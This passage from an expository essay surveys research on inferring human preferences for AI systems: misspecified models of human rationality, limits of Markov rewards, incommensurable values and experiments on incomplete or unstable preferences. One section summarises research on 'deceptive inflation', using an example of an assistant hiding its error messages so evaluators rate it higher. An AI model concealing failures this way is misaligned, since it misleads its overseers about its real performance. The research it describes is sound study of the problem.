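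This matters less than it may seem to, because a man with such a weak preference would hardly mind getting coffee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns reward functions very close to zero, and suggest excluding them. If the designer knows that the man prefers one drink to the other by at least 1, the man must choose tea either at least 73 per cent of the time or at most 27 per cent, so a small error can't make one preference look like the other. The result about discount factors is harder to dismiss because it doesn't need weak preferences, though it does require the observer to treat a bonus of 89 for walking along a pavement as a real possibility.

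### When better models do lead to better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a negative result about a machine that picks the reward parameters under which the observed actions are most probable. If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of observations, the true model could be arbitrarily close to the assumed one and still lead to a very large error in the inferred parameters.

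A dimmer switch illustrates Hong and colleagues' construction. A man sets it to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a machine infers that he likes bright rooms. But suppose that people who like dim rooms set the switch within a billionth of 0.8 one time in a thousand, while people who like bright rooms do so only about twice in a billion times. The man's setting is then 500,000 times as probable if he likes dim rooms. The machine's model is wrong about only one setting in a thousand, but the man's setting is one of those. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the model's error has to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

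Their main theorem excludes these cases by requiring a person's choices to respond smoothly to her rewards. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make her more likely to choose it again. The technical name for the condition is strong log-concavity, and a constant c measures how strongly it holds. Write θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones. Then

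average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and is 0 when the two are the same. The average on the right is over the situations she encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so the bound on the error falls by about 30 per cent.

The guarantee is stronger when c is larger. For a Boltzmann choice between two options at β = 1, c is about 0.2 if the difference in utility is at most 1, but only 0.045 if the difference can be as large as 3. This makes the guarantee more than four times weaker, because someone who nearly always picks the same option reveals little about how much she prefers it.

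Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions and rewards no larger than 1, mistaking 0.9 for 0.89 can cause a divergence of up to about 7.3. A model that assumes a coin is fair when it lands heads 99 per cent of the time has a divergence of only about 0.64. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect steady improvement as models get better, but the guaranteed limit on the error can be too loose to be of much use.

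Experiments in three simulated grids suggest that errors are usually much smaller than the worst case. A walker chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant goal of unknown value, with lava in between. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. Some walkers underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted. In both cases, the machine inferred the goal's value with little error when the walker behaved much as it assumed.

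They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The machine had to infer where the pad was. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed skilled play could infer that they were aiming for the spot where they crashed. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of the imitation of real players into the machine's model, the inferred position became more accurate. They found no sign that a small error in the model ruined the inference.

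However, each experiment had only one unknown number, and mixing in the right answer guarantees that the model moves towards it. A psychologist who corrects one bias but overlooks another might not improve the model so smoothly.

### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate ask what designers can guarantee for every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues assume that only one setting of the reward parameters fits the data best, which excludes the bonuses and penalties that cancel out. On the café street, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor barely matters if r is the only unknown, but it can reverse the recommendation if any stretch of pavement may carry a reward.

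The two papers also measure error differently. A man who prefers tea by 0.001 and a man who prefers coffee by 0.001 have nearly the same reward parameters, so confusing them is a tiny error for Hong and colleagues. For Skalse and Abate it is the largest possible error, because the two men rank the drinks in opposite orders. Multiplying every reward by 100, however, is a large error for Hong and colleagues and no error for Skalse and Abate.

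Skalse and Abate criticise both choices, pointing out that several reward functions fit the data in most real cases and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede that even simple navigation problems can violate it, and warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it. They also do not guarantee good performance in new environments, since some environments magnify small errors in the reward. Their optimism is therefore justified when designers already know the form of the reward function and need to estimate only a few numbers, but much less so when designers want to infer a person's values from scratch.

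### Options the person never had

A machine can also be wrong about what someone could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both bags infers that she likes flashy packaging.

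Suppose the robot initially thinks she is equally likely to care about value or packaging, and suppose the bag she prefers is worth 2 more to her than the other. At β = 1, she would pick the flashy bag 12 per cent of the time if she cared about value and 88 per cent of the time if she cared about packaging. When she buys the flashy bag, the robot therefore becomes 88 per cent sure that she cares about packaging. If it knew that she had seen only one bag, it would learn nothing from her purchase.

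Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. They used four simulated grids of 400 squares with a goal and some lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route open to her, and the robot inferred from it how she felt about lava and time. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

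| Routes the robot thought she had | Was the best route open to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some real ones and some others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not make the robot's route worse. A few very bad cases, with regrets of up to 24.7, raised the average in the last row. In these cases, the person chose the worst of the options the robot considered, and the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

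For example, suppose roadworks leave a commuter with routes of 50 and 60 minutes, and she takes the shorter one. A robot that assumes her options were 20, 30 and 50 minutes sees her choose the longest. If it starts with even odds that she likes or dislikes travelling, with every ten minutes worth 1 or −1 to her, and β is 1, it becomes 96 per cent sure that she likes travelling. If it adds the 60-minute route to those three, the figure falls to 88 per cent, because she could have travelled for longer and didn't. If it used only her two true options, the figure would be 27 per cent.

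Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This reduces the risk of the worst mistakes but doesn't prevent all harm. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that she had also considered avoiding the lava by never reaching it. This produced a regret of 0.666, although the robot's list included every option she had considered. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and in most of them the options were random, so the averages don't measure how common each mistake is in real life.

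### When a known bias is useful

Like optimism in the raffle, impatience can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the machine knows about it. Suppose r is either 2 or 6. A woman with a discount factor of 0.9 walks to the far café in both cases, so the machine learns nothing about r from her choice. If her discount factor is 0.5, she stops at the near café when r is 2 and walks on when r is 6, so the machine can infer r from a single choice. According to Hong and colleagues, *Human irrationality* (2021) showed that inference can be more accurate for an irrational person than for an optimal one when the type of irrationality is known.

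In the same paper, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality badly damaged inference, both in randomly generated environments and in a simulation of driving. But in many cases the machine only needed to assume the right type of bias. For instance, treating a short-sighted person as short-sighted gave much better results than the Boltzmann default, even when the machine was wrong about the form her short-sightedness took. This is consistent with the theorem about discount factors, which only rules out a guarantee of good results.

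### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, people judge a system's behaviour but may not see all of it. Leon Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, analysed this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that evaluators judge what they believe happened, while the designers treat those judgements as being about what really happened.

Suppose an assistant installs software and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure −1, so its work is worth 0.6 on average. If it hides its error messages, evaluators see a clean log every time. If they think a clean log means a 95 per cent chance of success, they value its work at 0.9. Training then favours hiding errors, although the software works no more often than before. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

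Lang and colleagues also describe overjustification, in which a system sacrifices real performance to make its good work visible. Suppose another assistant always succeeds, but evaluators who see only a brief log put its chance of success at 85 per cent and value its work at 0.7. A long report takes up user time worth 0.1 but raises their confidence to 99 per cent and their valuation to 0.88. Training favours the report, although the real value of the work falls from 1 to 0.9. They proved that if such training produces a policy that is best according to the evaluators' beliefs but not in reality, it must show at least one of the two faults.

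If designers know what evaluators see and how they form beliefs, they can account for both and sometimes recover the right rewards. In other cases, several reward functions remain possible however much feedback people give. In 2025 Lang and Patrick Forré proposed modelling evaluators' beliefs explicitly, and gave a relaxed condition under which the model needn't be exact. They suggested that the internal representations of large AI models might provide such a model, but the proposal was preliminary and untested.

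### Keeping several models of the person

A designer who doesn't know how patient someone is can give the machine several possible discount factors. Suppose the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, r is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and the woman walks to the far café. Her choice rules out only the combination of a discount factor of 0.5 and an r of 2, so the machine should assign a probability of two-thirds to r being 6. If it had assumed a discount factor of 0.5, it would have assigned a probability of 1.

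The three remaining combinations all favour the far café on the same street, so the machine can recommend it without knowing which is right. If the far café moves two steps further away, they no longer all favour it. A patient woman should still go there whether r is 2 or 6, but an impatient one would stop at the near café even if r is 6. The machine then has a reason to ask her or to look for better evidence. Watching her choose between these two cafés at other distances wouldn't be enough, because a patient woman with a mild preference can behave like an impatient one with a strong preference. A choice between rewards of known size would help. If she can have one loyalty stamp now or two in three steps' time, and two are worth twice as much as one, she should wait if her discount factor is 0.9 but not if it is 0.5.

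Uncertainty over several models protects a machine only against mistakes that at least one of the models avoids. If every model assumes that a woman knows about a café she never visits, the machine can become confident that she dislikes it, even if she has never heard of it. The designer cannot include every conceivable model either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine would then learn nothing about what she wants. The designer has to choose a set of models broad enough to include a good approximation of real people but narrow enough for the machine to learn from.

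If a person's behaviour is very improbable under every model on the list, that suggests the list is too narrow. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default when it observes a choice that its models treat as impossible. Errors are more dangerous when the behaviour looks ordinary, as with the shopper who buys the flashy peanuts. To guard against these errors, Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned reward functions carefully before relying on them, combining observed behaviour with other kinds of evidence, and choosing policies cautiously enough to allow for a wrong reward function.

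## Whether one scale can represent a person's values

Even with a perfect model of human error, a machine would still have to represent what people want as a reward function, which might be impossible for two reasons. Rewards depend only on the present state and action, but people also care about what happened earlier. Rewards also add up to a single number, but people may have no single measure for everything they value. Designers can largely solve the first problem, while philosophers still disagree about whether a single measure exists.

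### Keeping a promise

A man's neighbour sometimes asks him on Monday to feed her cat on Saturday. If he promises, he thinks he should feed it. If he says he can't, she hires a sitter, so he would rather go fishing than visit the cat. Suppose a model's state for Saturday includes the weather and where he is, but not what he said on Monday.

A reward function must then assign one number to feeding the cat and another to fishing, whether or not he promised. If feeding has the higher number, he should visit the cat even when the sitter is there, and if fishing does, he should break his promises. Adding the promise to the state solves the problem, because feeding the cat can then be worth 5 to him after a promise and −1 without one, while fishing is worth 1 either way.

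A machine that doesn't record the promise will also misinterpret his behaviour. If he promises half the time and always keeps his word, he appears to choose between the cat and the river at random. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that he values them equally.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied which tasks a reward function can express if it has no memory of earlier states. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of steps, and proved that under each definition some tasks cannot be expressed. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the walker's position and any of the four directions is acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason. If two policies are both optimal, so is any policy that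 follows one of them in some states and the other in the rest. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then going left from one square and up from the next is optimal too.

Another of their tasks is to take a different action in each of two states, like a man who wants fish on one evening and pasta on the other. The two varied plans, fish then pasta and pasta then fish, contain the same four pairings of dish and evening as the two plans that repeat a dish. Whatever reward each pairing gets, the two varied plans have the same combined total as the two repetitive ones, so the varied plans can't both score higher than both repetitive plans.

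Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express with a reward function, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks may not resemble human goals, so the experiment doesn't show how often people want something inexpressible. A further theorem, which matters more for machines that move between environments, shows that the same task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

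### The axiom behind a sum of rewards

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated what researchers call the reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what it takes for this to be true. They considered preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, or sequences of observations and actions. These preferences fit a reward function without memory exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

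u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The discount factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. For a step t and two histories A and B, the fifth axiom requires a person to be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives "t, then A" or B alone, with odds of 1 to γ(t). The second gives "t, then B" or A alone, with the same odds. Putting the same step in front of both histories therefore multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t).

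Without a promise, fishing is better than feeding the cat by 2. If a promise comes first, fishing should still be better by 2γ(t), or just as good if γ(t) is 0. But the man prefers feeding the cat after a promise, so γ(t) would have to be negative. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-state task breaks the axiom in the same way.

Someone whose preferences satisfy only the first four axioms still has a utility function over histories. A designer can define the reward for each step as how much that step raises the utility of the history so far, though the machine may need to remember the whole history to calculate it. The promise example is therefore an objection to rewards calculated without memory of the past, not to utility functions.

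### Giving the machine a memory

The simplest fix is to expand the state to include whatever matters. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others showed in 2022 that a simple procedure for constructing states makes the two-state task expressible. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so tracking 20 separate promises multiplies that number by more than a million.

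Temporal logic is a language for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A rule for the man could be "always, if he promises, he eventually feeds the cat". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that linear temporal logic can express the two-state task. But when chance is not involved, a policy either satisfies a rule or breaks it, so a rule can sort policies into only two groups. It can't rank feeding the cat on time above feeding it late and also rank feeding it late above leaving it hungry.

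A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018, can rank all three. It has a few modes, switches between them when certain events happen, and gives rewards that depend on the mode. The man's reward machine would start in a "free" mode and switch to "bound" when he promises. In the bound mode, it might give 5 for feeding the cat on time, 2 for feeding it late and −10 for not feeding it, and then return to "free". The mode records only the part of the past that the rewards depend on.

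All these repairs require the designer to know which parts of the past matter. A machine that has to learn this from what the man does on Saturdays would need to consider whether his choices depend on his promises, his mood or the football results.

Memory also can't help with every goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that no reward function makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. In expected utility theory, choosing randomly between options is never better than choosing the best one. Yet a father with one concert ticket and two daughters may think tossing a coin is better than giving the ticket to either one outright. A utility function can represent his view only if the outcome includes how he made the choice.

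Completeness, the axiom that any two options can be compared, raises a different problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that writing down a reward function rules out goals that involve incomparable options, because completeness is one of the five axioms. If such options exist, adding memory will not put them on one scale.

### Two careers and a small raise

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the argument that grew from such cases, which philosophers call the small-improvement argument. With a raise of £1,000 a year as the improvement, it goes like this:

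1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is still not better than the musical career.
4. The two original careers are therefore not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other.

No utility function fits the three premises. The first requires the two careers to have the same utility, say 10. If the raise adds 0.1, the legal career has a utility of 10.1, higher than the musical one, which contradicts the third premise. R. Duncan Luce, whose axiom underlies the Boltzmann formula, published an early version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

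Philosophers explain the case in four ways, each of which would require something different of a machine:

| Explanation | How the careers compare | What could represent this |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but she can't tell which | One utility function, with probabilities for what it might be |
| Vagueness | "Better" has no definite answer here, as "bald" has none for some heads | Several utility functions, one for each way of making "better" precise |
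| Incomparability | No relation of value holds between them | A ranking with gaps |
| Parity | They are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal | A ranking that tells parity apart from a gap |

A person may be unable to rank two careers because she doesn't know which is better, and this explanation would suit assistance games best. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that law is the better career, a slightly higher salary in law might raise that to 51 per cent, and she still wouldn't say that law was better. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a choice between coffee and jasmine tea. A woman may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what she doesn't know. A colleague suggested that the woman's memory of the coffee might fade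 before she tried the tea, so Chang added an example of two dresses that can be seen side by side. The reply is convincing for drinks and dresses, but less so for careers, since nobody can try out both lives.

Vagueness is harder to rule out. Chang also argues that if a legal career is worse than a musical one, adding a single dollar to its salary couldn't make it better. But losing a single hair can't make a man bald either, and most people conclude from this that "bald" is vague. Chang later agreed that the small-improvement argument is, on its own, consistent with vagueness.

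Chang's case for parity starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics suspect that vagueness is involved here too.

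According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz counts two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. A machine could represent parity by keeping every permissible ranking. A designer would then handle vagueness and parity in much the same way, using a set of utility functions with none singled out as correct.

### Liberty, friendship and the price of company

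Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common measure can settle every conflict between them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) stresses that this is a claim about the values themselves, and that on Berlin's view more information wouldn't reveal the correct weights for them because there aren't any.

Having many values doesn't by itself show that they can't be compared on one scale. A law that slightly inconveniences a few people to free thousands of prisoners is better than the status quo, although liberty and convenience are different values. Isaiah Berlin's claim that some values can't be compared this way is more plausible when much is at stake on both sides.

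Elizabeth Anderson argues that a comparison has no true answer if making it would serve no practical purpose. She gives three kinds of case. Ranking every work of art would be pointless. People sensibly leave some choices, such as what to do on a free Sunday, to whim. And some goods play such different roles in people's thinking that comparing them makes no sense. If a man could save his dying mother only by giving up a friendship, he would ask what he owed his mother and his friend rather than compare how much they were worth. Chang answers that people sometimes have to make the kind of comparison Anderson calls pointless, that few choices are matters of whim, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a valuable property.

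Raz considers an offer of a large sum to leave one's spouse for a month. Many people would indignantly refuse, and a machine that observed this would infer that they valued a month of company more than the money. Raz thinks the machine would misunderstand them, because being a companion partly consists in refusing to put a price on company. He doesn't believe that companionship is worth more than money, since people who take the money aren't acting against reason. If he is right, raising the offer until somebody accepts doesn't measure what the marriage was worth to them.

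### Experiments on people who can't choose

Incomplete preferences are hard to detect because most experiments make people choose. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave people 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. They won €15 if they drew a ball of their chosen colour, red or black. The first urn had a known mixture that changed across the choices from all red to all black, in steps of five balls. The second always had the same unknown mixture. Participants could also say they were indifferent and let a fair random device choose for them.

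Someone with a definite estimate for the unknown urn should use the random device at most once. For example, if she thinks the unknown urn has a 50 per cent chance of producing her colour, she is indifferent only when the known urn has 50 balls of that colour. About half the participants used the device more than once. Hardly anyone did so when a safe payment replaced the unknown urn, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

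But some people with complete preferences may like to randomise. The published version of Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) claims only that the pattern is inconsistent with completeness combined with another condition, certainty independence. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) develops a method for identifying which choices broad classes of complete preferences can explain. When choices didn't fit standard expected utility, more flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain them either. The paper concludes that people randomise because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge, and because they can't rank the options.

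In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) ran an online experiment in which more than 1,300 participants compared gambles and could skip comparisons. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers estimated each participant's preferences from her answers, used the estimate to predict her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that predicted choice. This gave her a reason to answer when she knew her preference and to report when she didn't know it.

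In the main sample, 39 per cent said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but they said this in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Among those who were sure of the word's probability, 36 per cent still said they couldn't rank a pair, so uncertainty about the word was not the main cause. With more complicated and ambiguous gambles, the share rose to 76 per cent.

Participants also made the same comparisons without the option to skip. Their choices were intransitive far more often, and gaps and indifference could explain about a third of these violations. Of the participants, 95 per cent reversed at least one preference they had stated when free to skip. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret the reversals as hidden incompleteness, partly because they were most common in the questions that other people skipped. A defender of Boltzmann rationality would expect reversals in the same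 questions, since people make more mistakes when options are close. The skipped comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest that gaps are real but rare in simple choices about money. Since money is itself a common measure, the 3 per cent figure is little evidence about choices between liberty and equality.

Annotators in RLHF usually have to choose too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced choices can make a fully rational person look error-prone. Suppose annotators split evenly between a frank answer and a tactful one. They also split evenly between the tactful answer and a slightly improved frank one, but 90 per cent prefer the improved frank answer to the original. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts that 64 per cent will prefer the improved frank answer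 to the tactful one. Training would then favour frankness, even though the annotators were evenly split between the two styles. The same choices could come from people who can't rank the two styles or from two groups with opposite tastes.

### The case for a single scale

Defenders of completeness argue that gaps in people's preferences leave them open to exploitation. Suppose the woman becomes a clarinettist and is later offered a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down. She can't rank it against music, so she may switch. She is then offered a musical career slightly worse than her first, and she may switch again. If she then pays a small fee to return to her first musical career, she ends up where she started but poorer.

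Unlike someone with cyclical preferences, she didn't prefer the first two swaps to staying where she was, so she could have refused them. John Broome thinks that by choosing law over music, she also rejects any worse musical career, and shouldn't accept one later unless she disowns her earlier choice. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can create a reason to stick to one by committing themselves to it. A machine could follow a rule like Broome's and never accept an option worse than one it has given up. But it would have to remember what it had given up, so a reward function that depended only on the present career wouldn't be enough.

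Defenders also argue that every act implies a trade-off, even if no one admits to making it. Suppose a council keeps an acre of woodland in one district, which delays ambulances by three minutes, and fells an acre in another to save one minute. Reversing both decisions would keep the same amount of woodland and save two minutes overall. To avoid such waste, the council has to trade woodland against minutes at a consistent rate. If it can also choose between plans by lottery, every plan without waste maximises some weighted sum of woodland kept and minutes saved.

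This is a strong argument for consistency, but it doesn't determine the rate. The council could keep both acres, fell both, or fell only the one that delays ambulances by three minutes, and none of these plans would be wasteful. A critic can accept that a sensible council acts as if it had a scale but deny that it had one before it decided. This matters when a machine is supposed to discover the scale from the council's earlier decisions.

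### Several numbers instead of one

A vector-valued reward gives each option a list of scores instead of a single number. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on everything and higher on at least one thing. Suppose the legal career scores 8 for income and 5 for fulfilment, and the musical career scores 4 and 9. Neither career is better than the other. A raise that lifts the legal career's income score to 8.1 makes that career better than it was, but still not better than the musical one, so all the premises of the small-improvement argument hold.

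This rule leaves too many pairs of options unranked. A musical career that scored 7.9 for income and 9 for fulfilment would still not rank above the original legal career, although almost anyone would prefer it. A designer can rank such pairs by limiting the weights. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom from expected utility theory. In the resulting model, as Nielsen and Rigotti describe it, a person has a set of utility functions and ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

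Suppose that income has a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and fulfilment has the rest. The legal career is then worth between 6.2 and 6.8, and the musical one between 6 and 7. Law is better when income's weight is 0.6 and music is better when it is 0.4, so neither career is better across the whole range. The legal career's raise doesn't change this, but a raise that took its income score above 10 would make law better at every weight in this range. The musical career with an income score of 7.9 easily beats the original legal career.

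Storing only the interval for each career would be simpler, but it would lose information. With the small raise, the legal career is worth between 6.24 and 6.86, which overlaps with its old interval of 6.2 to 6.8. From the intervals alone, a machine couldn't tell that she prefers the raise, but it could from the full set of utility functions, because every function assigns the career a higher value with the raise.

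Designers sometimes set limits on some values and maximise another. Suppose a taxi firm wants to carry as many passengers as possible while emitting an average of no more than 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide an hour. Plan A carries 5 passengers an hour and emits 10 kilograms, while plan B carries 8 but emits 14, so the firm prefers A. Plan C carries 3 and emits 4. If the firm splits its time equally between A and C, it carries an average of 4 passengers an hour and emits 7 kilograms. If it splits its time equally between B and C, it carries 5.5 and emits 9. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the firm now prefers the one with B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can violate the independence axiom. They also report a 2022 proof that vector-valued rewards can express more tasks than single-valued ones, but note that the extra tasks always violate at least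 one axiom.

### Who does the weighing?

Critics object that these representations only postpone the weighing. A machine may keep a set of utility functions, but it needs a rule for choosing an action, and that rule will settle the trade-off just as a weight would. If a machine chose a career for the woman by comparing each career's lowest value, it would choose law, at 6.2 against 6. If it compared the highest values, it would choose music, at 7 against 6.8. If it used the middle weight, both careers would be worth 6.5, and the smallest raise in the law job's pay would make it choose law.

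The objection is decisive for a machine that has to act alone. A self-driving car that must brake or swerve can't avoid choosing, since waiting for instructions is also a choice with consequences. Its designers have chosen a trade-off whether or not they wrote one down.

When there is time to ask, a program that uses a set of utility functions can leave the weighing to the person. A careers adviser program could discard the options that are worse under every function and let the woman choose between law and music. It would keep asking her until the salary in law rose enough to make law better under every function, whereas a program with a single scale would treat the two as a tie and recommend law as soon as the salary rose by a pound.

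The program would also need a different reason to consult the woman. In the off-switch game, a machine defers because the person has information it lacks. If the woman's preferences have a real gap, there is no hidden answer to learn, and a program that treats the gap as missing information could mistake her eventual choice of music for proof that music had been better all along. Incomplete preferences don't make a machine defer either, because they leave it free to pick any career. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reformulates the assistance game with a vector of payoffs for the machine, but designers would still have to add a rule that the person decides when the machine can't rank the options.

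## Preferences that depend on context and change over time

Whether a machine stores one utility function or several, it usually treats them as something a person already has and will keep. A man who books a cottage every summer shows four ways in which this can be false:

- A booking site asks him to choose between a cottage by the sea and one in the mountains. He has never thought about it, so he makes up his mind on the spot, and a differently worded question would have produced a different answer.
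- He prefers the sea when he travels with his children and the mountains when he travels alone.
- Over ten years he loses his taste for beaches and comes to prefer the mountains.
- The site earns more from mountain cottages and fills his screen with them until he prefers the mountains.

These cases call for different remedies, though all of them could be called "changing preferences". The site could ask him in several ways, record who is travelling, or keep its estimate up to date. None of this would help in the last case, because the site would be accurately recording a preference it had itself produced.

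### Preferences made up on the spot

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each one, and named the lowest price they would accept for it.

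Someone who prefers the safer of two bets should ask a higher price for it. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but after 83 per cent of those choices they put a higher price on the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only 6 per cent of the time. Students who reversed had rated their original preferences as just as strong as students who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

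Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little. On average, the students priced the riskier bets $3.56 above their average payout and the safer bets 7 cents below. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. Reversals were less common when other students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept, but when these students chose the safer bet, they still priced the riskier one higher about half the time.

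Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled with their own money. The players put a higher price on the bet they had rejected after 81 per cent of their safer choices and 10 per cent of their riskier ones. When the bets lost money on average, they asked too little for the ones with a large possible loss, so it is unlikely that they had asked high prices just to keep playing. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

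A machine learning from a student's choices between two bets would infer that she preferred the safer one, but it would infer the opposite from the prices she set on them. If it combined both kinds of evidence under Boltzmann rationality, it would treat the contradiction as noise and conclude that she hardly cared which bet she got, even though she had said she did care.

People's choices between bets are slanted, as well as the prices they put on them. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 experiments, students chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the riskier one had the bigger possible loss, and 34 per cent of the time when the safer one did. The size of the loss made no such difference to their prices. This is a problem for defenders of fixed rankings, who can reply that only the prices are wrong, because anchoring on the prize is a bias that designers can model in the planner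 while trusting the choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic seem to have thought along these lines in 1972, when they wrote that strategies like anchoring do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values". If choosing draws attention to losses and pricing draws attention to winnings, somebody has to decide which method comes closer to what people want.

Preferences between two options can also shift when a third is added. Suppose a diner is choosing between an excellent restaurant 25 minutes away and a decent one five minutes away. A guide adds a third, which is good but 35 minutes away. She has no reason to choose it, since the excellent restaurant is better and nearer, but it makes the excellent restaurant look more attractive. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this decoy effect in 1982 with students who chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers.

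If every option had a fixed utility, adding a new option could make people choose the others less often, but never more often. The Boltzmann formula therefore can't produce a decoy effect. The remedies for the red and blue buses don't help either, because they assume that a new option competes mainly with similar ones. Later work by Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, published in 2014, found that decoys worked when experimenters described the options in numbers, but rarely when people could see or taste them. Decoys could therefore still affect people who use an assistant that lists its suggestions with prices and star ratings.

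### When the data leave out the situation

Some preferences look unstable only because the observer is missing a fact. If the booking site doesn't record who is travelling, the man seems to choose between the sea and the mountains at random. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such facts hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but that the learning system doesn't receive. The site can fix this by asking whether the children are coming, just as adding a promise to the model's state explained why a man sometimes fed his neighbour's cat.

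In RLHF, developers pool comparisons from many people, so the data often don't show whose preference each comparison reflects. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on university applications and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

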